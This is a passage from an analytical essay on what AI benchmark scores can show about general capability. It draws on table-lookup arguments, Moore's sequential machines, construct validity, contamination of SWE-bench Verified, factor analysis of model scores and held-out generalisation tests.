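The calculation assumes that each entry covers a single input, but a rule can cover a huge number. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist using a short list of keywords. If the user mentioned "father", it might ask what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. In the 20-word example, about 0.2 per cent of inputs contain any given word, so a single keyword rule covers about 2 × 10^77 inputs. Weizenbaum's rules gave shallow replies, but a larger collection of narrower rules could do much better.

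Block thought that a few stored conversations plus a "bag of tricks" like Weizenbaum's might do as well as most people in a Turing test. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) excludes this version of the thought experiment and requires the table to be exhaustive. That is reasonable in a debate about definitions, since it is unclear how well a vaguely described set of tricks would do or whether it would lack intelligence. But for someone evaluating language models, a large collection of partial rules is a more serious alternative to a general ability than an exhaustive table is, because the collection could fit inside a model.

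For example, suppose the table system keeps its 100 two-step procedures and gains a rule that splits longer tasks into consecutive pairs and runs the stored procedure for each pair. It can now solve all 10,000 four-step tasks and every longer task with an even number of steps. It still fails all 1,000 three-step tasks, because one operation is left over and it has no procedure for a single operation. An evaluator who tested only four-step tasks would see a perfect score on 10,000 problems, calculate that the system could not have stored them all, and wrongly conclude that it could combine operations freely.

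Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, faces the same difficulty with a test he designed to prevent memorisation. A system must predict the next signal in a stream of ten-bit signals. Many of the tasks use repeating cycles of seven signals in which no bit is on twice in a row. There are 29^10, or about 4 × 10^14, such cycles, too many for a trillion-weight model to store even at one bit per cycle. One task shows patterns that move one place to the right at each step, then gives the system a new pattern to continue. Šprogar concedes that a system with a built-in shifting mechanism would pass without learning anything from the examples. He therefore considers a pass meaningful only if the system's developers did not know the tests.

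### Moore's sequential machines

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore worked out how much an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine from its inputs and outputs. His *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* deals with machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, and the state determines the output.

A teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a box with two buttons, 0 and 1, and a light. For an hour, the experimenter presses the buttons in various orders. Button 0 always turns the light off and button 1 always turns it on. A machine with two states, "on" and "off", would behave this way, but so would a machine with many more states that counts the presses and ignores both buttons after the millionth.

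Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results in that experiment but would behave differently in some other one. Konigsberg's claim that behaviour can never settle the matter is right in this sense, if we know nothing else about the machine.

A limit on the number of states changes the result. If two machines each have at most n states, start from known states, and differ in behaviour, then some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs makes them give different outputs. To prove this, we group the 2n states of both machines by the output each state gives. We then repeatedly split any group in which the same input leads two members to states in different groups. If a round produces no new split, no later round will either. Since 2n states allow at most 2n − 1 splits, the process ends within that many rounds, and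 any states still grouped together always give the same outputs for the same inputs.

If the experimenter knows that the box has at most two states, and can reset it to the same state each time, she can determine its behaviour completely by trying all eight sequences of three presses. With up to ten states, she would need to try all 524,288 (2^19) sequences of 19 presses.

The same contrast applies to the toy systems. With unlimited storage, a table can match the composing system on any finite set of tasks. But a table with room for only 200 procedures uses 100 of them on the two-step benchmark, which leaves room for at most 100 three-step tasks. Any 101 different three-step tasks must therefore include at least one that it fails, and three chosen at random would include one more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

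A finite test of learning can mislead too. A system that could learn five new operations but not a sixth would look like the learning system in any test with five lessons or fewer. Šprogar's test of whether every input leaves a permanent trace in a system's memory has a similar limit. Strictly, keeping every trace would require a memory that grows forever, so the test can show only that the system did not forget within a certain period.

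Every real computer has a finite number of states, so Moore's bound applies to it, but the bound is far too large to use in practice. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states. A machine with 20 bits has about a million states, so an experimenter might need sequences of two million inputs, and no experiment could try all such sequences. The limit of 200 procedures was useful because we also knew that the system used its memory to store one procedure per task.

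### Anderson's mimicry argument

Even if an evaluator could try every input, she might not learn how a system works. The psychologist John Anderson made this argument in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), when psychologists were debating how people rotate a shape in their minds, as in Shepard and Metzler's experiment. Some thought people turn something like a picture, while others thought they update something like a list of statements describing where each part lies.

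Anderson argued that behaviour alone cannot decide between them, because a theory always combines a representation with a process that works on it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Suppose a system turns an input x into an internal representation E(x), applies a process P, and reads out the answer with D, so that its output is D(P(E(x))). A rival system can store f(E(x)) instead, where f is any one-to-one recoding that replaces each representation with a different one without losing information. The rival's process undoes the recoding, applies P and recodes the result. Its read-out then undoes the recoding and applies D, so the rival gives the same output as the original system for every x.

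Response times do not necessarily distinguish a system that turns a picture from one that updates a description in small steps either, since both take longer over larger rotations. Critics replied that a mimicking process may have to be so complicated or slow that nobody would prefer it as an explanation. Anderson claimed only that behavioural data cannot settle the question on their own, and he accepted that simplicity and evidence from the brain could favour one theory.

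This kind of mimicry is fairly harmless when the question is whether a system can expand its repertoire. A twin of the composing system could store letters as the numbers 1 to 26, and reverse *planet* by reversing a list of six numbers and converting them back to letters. No test of outputs could tell the twins apart, but the difference wouldn't matter here, because both have ten operations and a rule for combining them. Anderson's argument is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know the format in which a system stores information, but much less of a problem for one who wants to predict which new tasks the system will solve, since systems that behave alike on every input will solve the same tasks.

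### What a random sample establishes

Evaluators can't try every input, but they can estimate how often a system would succeed by testing it on tasks drawn at random from a stated task distribution. Suppose it solves 90 out of 100. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, and the usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 84 to 96 per cent. If evaluators drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true success rate. (The approximation is a little off for rates this close to 100 per cent. A more accurate method gives 83 to 94.)

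Even a perfect score does not rule out failures on untested tasks. A system that fails 3 per cent of the tasks in the distribution still has about a 5 per cent chance of solving all 100 tasks in a random sample.

Shieber uses sampling to infer a general capacity from a few conversations. He says, for the sake of argument, that a system has the capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible inputs, and he sets the pass mark at three-quarters of a random sample of k inputs. The probability that a system without the capacity passes is then less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. The samples can be this small because the pass mark is well above one-half. Systems that succeed on 49 and 51 per cent of inputs fall on opposite sides of the definition, but telling them apart would take a very large sample.

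Sampling also completes Shieber's argument from size. A machine built with advance knowledge of the questions could store answers to just those questions, so its table would grow only in proportion to the length of the test. If the questions are random, the machine has to be ready for a large share of all possible inputs, which requires an impossibly large table. Shieber compares a test without random questions to a "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics the program can handle. Someone who reads the transcript later cannot tell whether the questions were random, and readers of benchmark results have the same problem when developers could have seen the questions.

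These calculations apply only to the distribution the tasks came from. If an evaluator gave the table system more two-step tasks, her estimate for those tasks would become more precise, but she would learn nothing about three-step tasks.

### Counting combinations in Skill-Mix

*Skill-Mix*, a 2023 test by Yu, Kaur and colleagues, applied the argument from size to language models without assuming that the model stores a complete table. The researchers listed 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or showing self-serving bias, and 100 topics, such as sewing. They picked k skills and a topic at random and asked a model to demonstrate all k skills in a short text about the topic. Language models graded the texts, and people checked some of the grades.

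The number of combinations grows quickly with k. There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills out of 101, and adding a topic raises the number to 7.9 billion. The researchers calculated that a model's training data would probably not contain most of these combinations. GPT-4, then the leading model, did reasonably well with five skills, and they took this as a sign that it was combining skills in ways it had not seen in training.

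The number of combinations alone does not support this conclusion, since the training data may contain even more passages. Suppose there are 100 billion short passages, and each skill and each topic appears independently in 1 per cent of them. A passage then contains a given combination of five skills and a topic with probability 0.01^6, or 10^−12. The expected number of examples is 0.1, so around 90 per cent of combinations never appear. But if each skill appears in 2 per cent of passages, the expected number rises to 3.2 and most combinations appear at least once. Adding a sixth skill lowers it to about 0.06. The argument therefore depends on how common the skills are and whether they tend to occur together, but an evaluator can strengthen it by adding another skill.

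A good result is strong evidence that a model doesn't retrieve a stored text for each combination of skills. It doesn't show how freely the model combines skills, because the model might have learned to combine certain pairs and then put those pairs together, like the table system with the splitting rule. The test also doesn't involve learning a new skill.

### Whether generality is undecidable

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every system, whether it has artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as time and memory. A system qualifies if it meets nine conditions, including success on most tasks, improvement from experience, and success on combinations of tasks it can solve separately.

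Majumdar also makes the point about sampling more generally. For a finite family of tasks, a system's lowest average score across all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task, because one distribution contains only that task. No system with a weakness can therefore be general under every distribution. He also proves that shifting the distribution can make a system fail the requirement to succeed on most tasks. He describes these shifts as arbitrarily small, but his theorem covers only shifts larger than the failure rate allowed by the definition. If the table system is allowed to fail 1 per cent of tasks, moving 2 per cent of the probability from two-step to three-step tasks disqualifies it, but moving half a per cent does not.

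According to another theorem, no finite set of observations can settle whether a system qualifies under every possible distribution. The published proof uses two distributions, one in which the system never fails and one in which it fails more often than the definition allows. A large enough random sample would normally distinguish them, because failures would appear in only one. The proof would be more convincing if the two failure rates were just above and just below the permitted level, but it would then show only that borderline cases are hard to decide, as they are for Shieber.

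The undecidability claim rests on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953. By this theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of input-output behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. This is because a program may never finish. A program could first run some calculation and then, if the calculation ends, behave like a generally intelligent system. If another program could always decide whether such a program was general, it could also decide whether any calculation ends, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

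Majumdar applies the theorem to systems that keep within a fixed budget, but the reasoning fails for them. If a system has to answer within a set number of steps, the evaluator can run it for that many steps and see what it does. Majumdar himself assumes that a procedure can simulate each system on each task up to its budget limit. With a finite number of tasks and a computable measure of performance, the evaluator could run every task and calculate whether the system meets the conditions. With infinitely many tasks, she could run enough of them to cover 99.9 per cent of the probability, which would give the success rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. Only systems very close to the threshold would remain undecided.

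Whether a system meets the definition can become undecidable again if the definition requires success on every one of infinitely many tasks and allows more time and memory for longer ones. For systems of bounded size on a bounded set of tasks, the question is decidable, and the obstacle is the amount of computation. Running 1,100 toy tasks takes a moment, but running 10^80 inputs of 20 words is impossible in practice.

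Rice's theorem also allows proofs about particular programs, since it rules out only a single method that works for all of them. Someone who can read the composing system's rule can prove without a long test that, given enough memory and time, the system can solve tasks of any length. It can perform each of the ten operations, and if it can complete a chain of n steps, it can complete one of n + 1 by applying the next operation to the result.

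## What scores are valid evidence of, singly and together

Evaluators usually label a score with the name of an ability, such as "reasoning", rather than presenting it only as a success rate on a stated distribution of tasks. Readers then expect the system to do well wherever that ability is useful. Whether the label fits is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures.

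### Giving a score a name

The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait such as anxiety directly. In a 1955 paper, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such a trait a construct and argued that it gets its meaning from a network of predictions. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, its scores should rise before an operation and agree with other signs of anxiety. When those predictions fail, something is wrong with the questionnaire or with the theory of anxiety.

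An evaluator who likewise called the two-step benchmark score "ability to combine operations" would be predicting that a system with full marks will also solve three-step tasks. The table system scores 100 but fails three-step tasks. Its score is still accurate, but the name is wrong for any group of systems that includes tables.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how carefully the makers of language-model benchmarks justify such names. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of the irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine reviewers went through those and kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

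Of these, 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of the definitions were of disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or gave margins of error when comparing results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. These figures describe what the articles contain, so a benchmark may still be good even if its article doesn't defend it. The coding also involved a fair amount of judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

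The review's worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics. They are less comfortable treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning, because a model can also fail at the reading comprehension or arithmetic the problems require. Similarly, a model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, is poor evidence of how it would do on similar problems with large numbers. AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper.

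Comparing results across many benchmarks is another way to check the names. Two tests of reasoning should rank models similarly, and a test of something else should rank them differently. (Kalaitzidis's discriminative validity test distinguishes mechanisms, whereas this comparison distinguishes named abilities.) Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight, four because leading models scored too close to average ones and four because formatting problems distorted the results. Among the remaining 48, knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as benchmarks of the same ability agreed with each other.

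The researchers also tried to predict individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they gave every model either one ability level for both or a separate level for each. They then calculated the probability that the prediction favoured a randomly chosen correct answer over a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate levels raised this probability by 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other reasoning, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" therefore differed slightly more from one another than from knowledge benchmarks.

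The format of the answers also affected the rankings. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared ability. Some tests also seemed not to measure what their names suggest. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased or may just reason badly, and the rankings on BBQ accuracy matched those on reasoning tests better than those on other bias tests.

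If some models are better than others at everything, tests of separate abilities will rank them similarly. Similar rankings on knowledge and reasoning tests therefore don't show that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove any such general difference between models before comparing the tests.

### When sound inferences fail in a chain

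Identifying the ability a score measures is only one step in inferring performance elsewhere. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 algebra problems. An evaluator may infer that it would solve about 90 per cent of similar problems, that it is good at algebra, that it can help engineers with their calculations, and that their designs will improve as a result. Each inference needs its own evidence. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that the whole chain can fail even when good evidence supports each inference.

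Suppose a study of the toy systems covers composing systems, learning systems and systems that fail everything, and finds that success on two-step tasks perfectly predicts success on three-step tasks. A second study covers table systems and learning systems, and finds that success on three-step tasks perfectly predicts which systems will gain all 21 new tasks after a lesson in the eleventh operation. Both findings are correct, but together they don't show that a perfect two-step score predicts learning, because the composing system, which the second study left out, has that score and learns nothing.

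To catch such gaps, Reynolds compares the end of each step with the start of the next on five points: the system, the population of tasks, the test conditions, the outcome and the period. In one invented example, a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99 per cent of the made-up citations in memos from a product that searches a legal database. Neither figure measures how often the search misses an important ruling. If it does so on 20 per cent of requests and the lawyers do not look for missing rulings, a fifth of the finished memos will be defective.

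Some vendors have made a similar unsupported inference, advertising their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false or invented statements) because the tools draw on trusted databases. Reynolds cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, who found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters produced hallucinations on more than 17 per cent of queries.

The chain can also break when adjacent studies match on all five points. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft contains a defect, and Z whether the memo is still defective after review. The rate of final defects for systems with a given score is

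P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B),

where the sum runs over the possible values of D. A study of reviewers may provide only P(Z | D), the average over all systems. It can stand in for P(Z | D, B) if the benchmark score gives no further information about the review once we know whether the draft is defective.

Suppose a high-scoring and a low-scoring system each draft 100 memos. Ten of the high scorer's drafts are defective and 30 of the low scorer's, and reviewers fix 36 of the 40, or 90 per cent. If that rate held for each system, the high scorer would have one defective memo left and the low scorer three. But the high scorer's mistakes may be harder to spot. If reviewers fix only six of its ten defective drafts and all 30 of the low scorer's, the high scorer would have four defective memos left and the low scorer none. A firm that relied on the benchmark would then have bought the worse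 system for this purpose.

A firm can avoid the problem by testing finished memos from its own work, because it knows what kind of memo it needs. Someone who claims that a system can expand into new domains can't do this, because the claim covers tasks that nobody has specified yet.

### Tests made for people

Many benchmarks reuse questions from human exams. A short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in familiar ways, and examiners choose questions that expose those misunderstandings. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) argues that the same exam is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways people do.

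"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" represents each interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives an answer to every question x about it. The correct interpretation is f*. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that people might have, including mistaken ones, and F_l contains those that a language model might have. A keystone is a set of questions S that a person can answer entirely correctly only if their interpretation is f*. A model has "Potemkin understanding" if its f matches f* on every question in S but differs from f* on some other question.

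A keystone is a valid test for models if F_l = F_h or, more generally, if every mistaken interpretation open to the model is also open to people. The two-step benchmark is probably a keystone for people who are learning to combine operations. It would expose a person who applies the operations in the wrong order, and anyone who can follow all 100 pairs of instructions can almost certainly follow a third instruction as well. The table system has a weakness that people do not have, so it passes a test that would work well in a classroom.

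An exam cannot show whether a model's errors resemble human ones. Examiners have to ask further questions of the models that passed and check for mistakes that passing should have ruled out. They must decide separately how many such mistakes matter. Under the strict definition, one wrong answer outside the keystone is enough for Potemkin understanding, and few people would avoid such an error on any interesting concept.

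Reynolds describes evidence of this problem from Jung and colleagues (2026), who gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. The scores correlated much as theories of human attitudes predict. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores. But ranking the models by their behaviour in matching practical tasks produced a different order, which was reversed for sexism and racism. The questionnaires were therefore not a good guide to the models' behaviour, even though their scores showed the kind of correlation that helps validate them for people.

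### Exposure to the test items

A benchmark's scores can also lose their validity after its release, when its questions and answers enter training data. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, is a well-documented case. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, a model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before programmers fixed or added it. The model writes a change to the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works.

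OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier version and remove the unfair ones. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

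Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected solutions that worked. Others checked for features that the description had not asked for. By this count, about 82 of the 500 problems were close to impossible for a solver who had only the description. A solver who failed those 82 and solved the rest would score about 84 per cent, not far above the best result at the time.

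GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the suggestion that the option might have been added in about version 4.1 of the software, which it could have learned from published release notes. Faulty problems like this one can help detect exposure, because an answer that contains an undisclosed name points strongly to memory, while a correct answer to a fair problem may come from either skill or memory.

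OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID number. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5's questions had not given too much away.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure and no longer show meaningful improvement in real programming. The first claim is well supported, although OpenAI did not estimate how many points exposure added. The second is harder to establish. Exposure makes a score weaker evidence of skill, but it does not show that the skill is missing, because a model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out. In terms of the toy systems, a composing system may have stored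 the answer to a task it could have solved anyway.

The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In its checks of that benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases of exposure, and no model reproduced a complete fix. It also called for more tests that experts write privately. Private questions prevent this kind of memorisation, but they would not have revealed that the table system relies on stored procedures, because those procedures work on texts it has never seen.

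### Does success on many tests show one general ability?

If one benchmark is weak evidence of a general ability, many together might be stronger evidence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, contributes to performance on all of them.

Factor analysis is a way to look for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced such correlations between tests. When there is a single factor, a test's correlation with it is called the test's loading, and the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

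Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied a closely related method, principal component analysis, to AI models. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, called the first component. His data covered 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but he had scores for only 42 per cent of the combinations. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 pairs of them correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.82.

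For the 19 models with scores on all five of a core set of benchmarks, the first component captured 90 per cent of the variation. In people, it usually captures 40 to 60 per cent. Part of the difference comes from progress over time, since newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend in scores over release date, the mean correlation between the five benchmarks fell to 0.71 and the first component's share fell to 77 per cent. These two figures are consistent, because if k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component captures (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation, which is 0.77 for five tests at 0.71.

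When Krakauer then removed the first component, MATH (competition mathematics) still correlated with GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) at 0.59, and GSM8K with the programming test HumanEval at 0.53. Most of the other correlations were negative, including −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, and the average over all ten pairs was −0.24. He interprets this as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others.

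The negative average is not good evidence of such trade-offs, because the method makes it almost inevitable. The first component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so once it is removed, the five remaining values for each model must add up to about zero. A model above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. When five quantities vary equally and always add up to zero, their average correlation is −1/4. The two pairs that stayed positively correlated are more interesting, but Krakauer's statistical test did not confirm a second factor.

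The "fall" in his title is also uncertain. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92 per cent among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, but the later group contained only four models. Some of these benchmarks were also becoming too easy for the best models. When most models score near the maximum, chance accounts for more of the small differences between them, and correlations tend to fall even if the underlying abilities have not changed.

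### Thomson's reply to Spearman

Even a strong and stable general factor would not show that a general ability exists. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that test scores can correlate in the same way when the tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities.

Suppose there are 1,000 small abilities, and being good at one makes a person no more likely to be good at another. Each test draws on 500 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of their levels in those 500. Any two tests will share about 250 abilities. If each ability has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 500, and the covariance between two tests is 250. The correlation is therefore 250/500 = 0.5, even though there is no general ability. With five such tests, the first component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60 per cent, of the variation, which is at the top of the usual human range.

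More generally, if each test draws on a share p of the abilities, the tests correlate at about p. Krakauer's mean correlation of 0.71, after removing the time trend, is what we would expect if each benchmark drew on about 710 of the 1,000 abilities.

The same calculation works for a population of table systems. Suppose each table has a 50 per cent chance of containing the procedure for each of the 1,000 three-step tasks. Two benchmarks that each test 500 of these procedures, chosen at random, would correlate at about 0.5, even if they shared no questions, because a procedure works on any text. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that some systems have more general ability than others, although every system is a table and none can combine anything.

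Differences in table size produce an even stronger effect. Suppose table sizes are spread evenly from almost none of the 1,000 procedures to almost all of them, and the two benchmarks test completely different procedures, 500 each. Variation in table size contributes 500²/12, or about 20,833, to the variance of each score, and chance differences in which procedures a table contains contribute 500/6, or about 83. Only the first part is common to both benchmarks, so their scores correlate at 20,833/20,916, or about 0.996, and the general factor behind that correlation is the size of the repertoire.

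Something like this may be happening with real models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in ordinary factor analyses of language models is largely a stand-in for model size, measured by the number of weights. The thesis proposes a statistical model in which size influences a few capabilities, and benchmark scores reflect those capabilities plus some measurement error. When Kearns fitted it to results from a public leaderboard, it described the scores better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than an earlier method, which uses principal component analysis to condense benchmark scores into a few capability estimates and doesn't account for measurement error.

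This supports the suspicion that the general factor mostly reflects size, but it doesn't show how size improves performance. A larger network may store more procedures, or it may learn better ways of combining the ones it has, and either would raise its scores on many tests at once.

Correlations between scores also depend on differences between systems, so they cannot detect an ability that all the systems have to the same degree. If every model in Krakauer's sample could combine operations equally well, that ability might be essential to every score and still contribute nothing to the general factor. The factor can help predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, but it does not show how any particular model works.

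Testing more subjects does not solve this problem. Reynolds borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" things as green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Similarly, success in law, mathematics and programming fits both the hypothesis that a system is generally capable and the hypothesis that it does well only on short, self-contained questions in familiar formats. Success in a fourth subject with the same kind of question would also fit both, but a long task that requires the system to find its own information could distinguish them.

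### Ten domains and one number

A well-known attempt to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) is also based on factor analysis of human test results. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities according to a century of research on how test scores correlate. The ten domains, which include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, vision and speed, each count for 10 per cent of the total.

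GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. That domain comes closest to measuring the difference between the learning system and the composing system. If both toy systems were perfect in the other nine domains, the composing system would score 90 per cent and the learning system 100. A reader who saw only the totals would think the composing system was a slightly weaker version of the learning system, and would not know that it cannot learn anything.

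Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for missing abilities. Other kinds of average are less forgiving. For two domains with scores of 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 50. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 30, and the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals, is 18. All three belong to a family with a parameter p:

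M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p)/n)^(1/p).

M_p is the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the harmonic mean when p is −1, and the geometric mean in the limit as p approaches 0. Fourati's measure averages M_p over all p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24 per cent on this measure, compared with 58 per cent for the arithmetic mean (Fourati's figure, which is a point higher than the original) and 16 per cent for the geometric mean.

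The objection is sound, but the replacement numbers are somewhat arbitrary. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant, and the result of 16 depends on the size of that constant. A constant 1,000 times larger would still represent negligible ability but would double GPT-5's geometric mean to about 32. Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles, which is closer to 24 per cent than to 58. This is weak support, since a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are not on the same scale.

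Whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another depends on what the score is for. In a routine office job, speed may partly compensate for a small working memory. But if the question is whether a system will expand its repertoire, nothing in the other nine domains can compensate for an inability to learn, so the ten separate results are more useful than any average of them. Averages can also hide differences within a domain. Dhar and colleagues note that two systems can have the same mean score when one fails only the easiest tasks and the other only the hardest.

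### Rankings without reliable scores

Benchmarks have helped the field advance despite these faults. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He believes they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and he has studied why they drove progress anyway. For example, in the 2012 contest on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin and set off the rise of deep learning. The comparison with other methods persuaded people, and it would have been just as persuasive if every entrant's score had been ten points too high.

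A benchmark can rank systems correctly even when its scores are wrong. Suppose two models would solve 70 and 60 per cent of a set of fresh problems, and exposure to the test adds ten points to each. Their scores of 80 and 70 are too high, but the better model still comes first. If exposure instead adds 15 points to the weaker model and nothing to the stronger one, the order is reversed. Rankings are most reliable when errors affect all the systems about equally, which is hard to verify when developers keep their training data secret.

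A ranking may also depend on how evaluators run the test. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but 0.25 on four others where differences in prompting affected the format of the answers. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both studies.

Even a reliable ranking may not carry over to other tasks. Dhar and colleagues found that models rank in noticeably different orders on ARC-AGI and on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. The toy systems also change order. The composing system beats the table system on three-step tasks but loses to it when the test is learning the eleventh operation, so even accurate measurement can't give one ranking that holds for both.

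## Tests that vary the problem

An evaluator can find out what a score hides by altering the tasks in one respect and seeing whose score survives.

For decades, researchers in language processing tested systems on new examples of the same kind as those used in training. They split a collection of examples at random, trained a system on one part and tested it on the other. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) report in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that such tests quickly lost their value. Scores on GLUE, a set of language tasks released in 2018, rose from between 60 and 70 to over 90 in less than a year. Meanwhile, other researchers kept finding modest changes to the examples that made high-scoring models fail.

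### Choosing what to hold out

Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers containing 619 experiments on generalisation and published their classification, the GenBench taxonomy, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. It groups experiments by why researchers ran them, what kind of generalisation they tested, how the test data differed from the training data, where the difference came from, and at which stage of training it entered. The six kinds are generalisation to new combinations of known parts, new grammatical forms, other tasks, other languages, other domains, and data without the accidental regularities of the training set.

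The taxonomy also describes the difference between training and test data mathematically. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x, and p(y | x) the probability that y is the right output for it. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. The three-step toy tasks are an example, since the instructions are longer but "reverse" means the same thing. In a label shift, the same input has a different correct output. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. A system trained only on software reviews has no data from which to learn the second meaning, so it is unclear what would count as good generalisation. Researchers usually turn such cases into covariate shifts, for example by adding the type of product to the input.

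Different held-out tests separate different toy systems:

| Held-out feature | Test | Table system | Composing system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | New texts for the same 100 pairs of operations | passes | passes | passes |
| Wording | "Flip" in place of "reverse" | fails unless it knows the word | fails unless it knows the word | fails unless it knows the word |
| Combinations | 20 pairs left out of training | fails | passes | passes |
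| Length | Three-step tasks | fails | passes | passes |
| Domain | Arithmetic, which none of the ten operations can do | fails | fails | fails |

Withholding combinations exposes the table system if the evaluator chooses the pairs carefully. If she withholds "reverse, then delete the vowels" but keeps "delete the vowels, then reverse", a table that ignored order would still get the withheld task right, because both orders give the same result.

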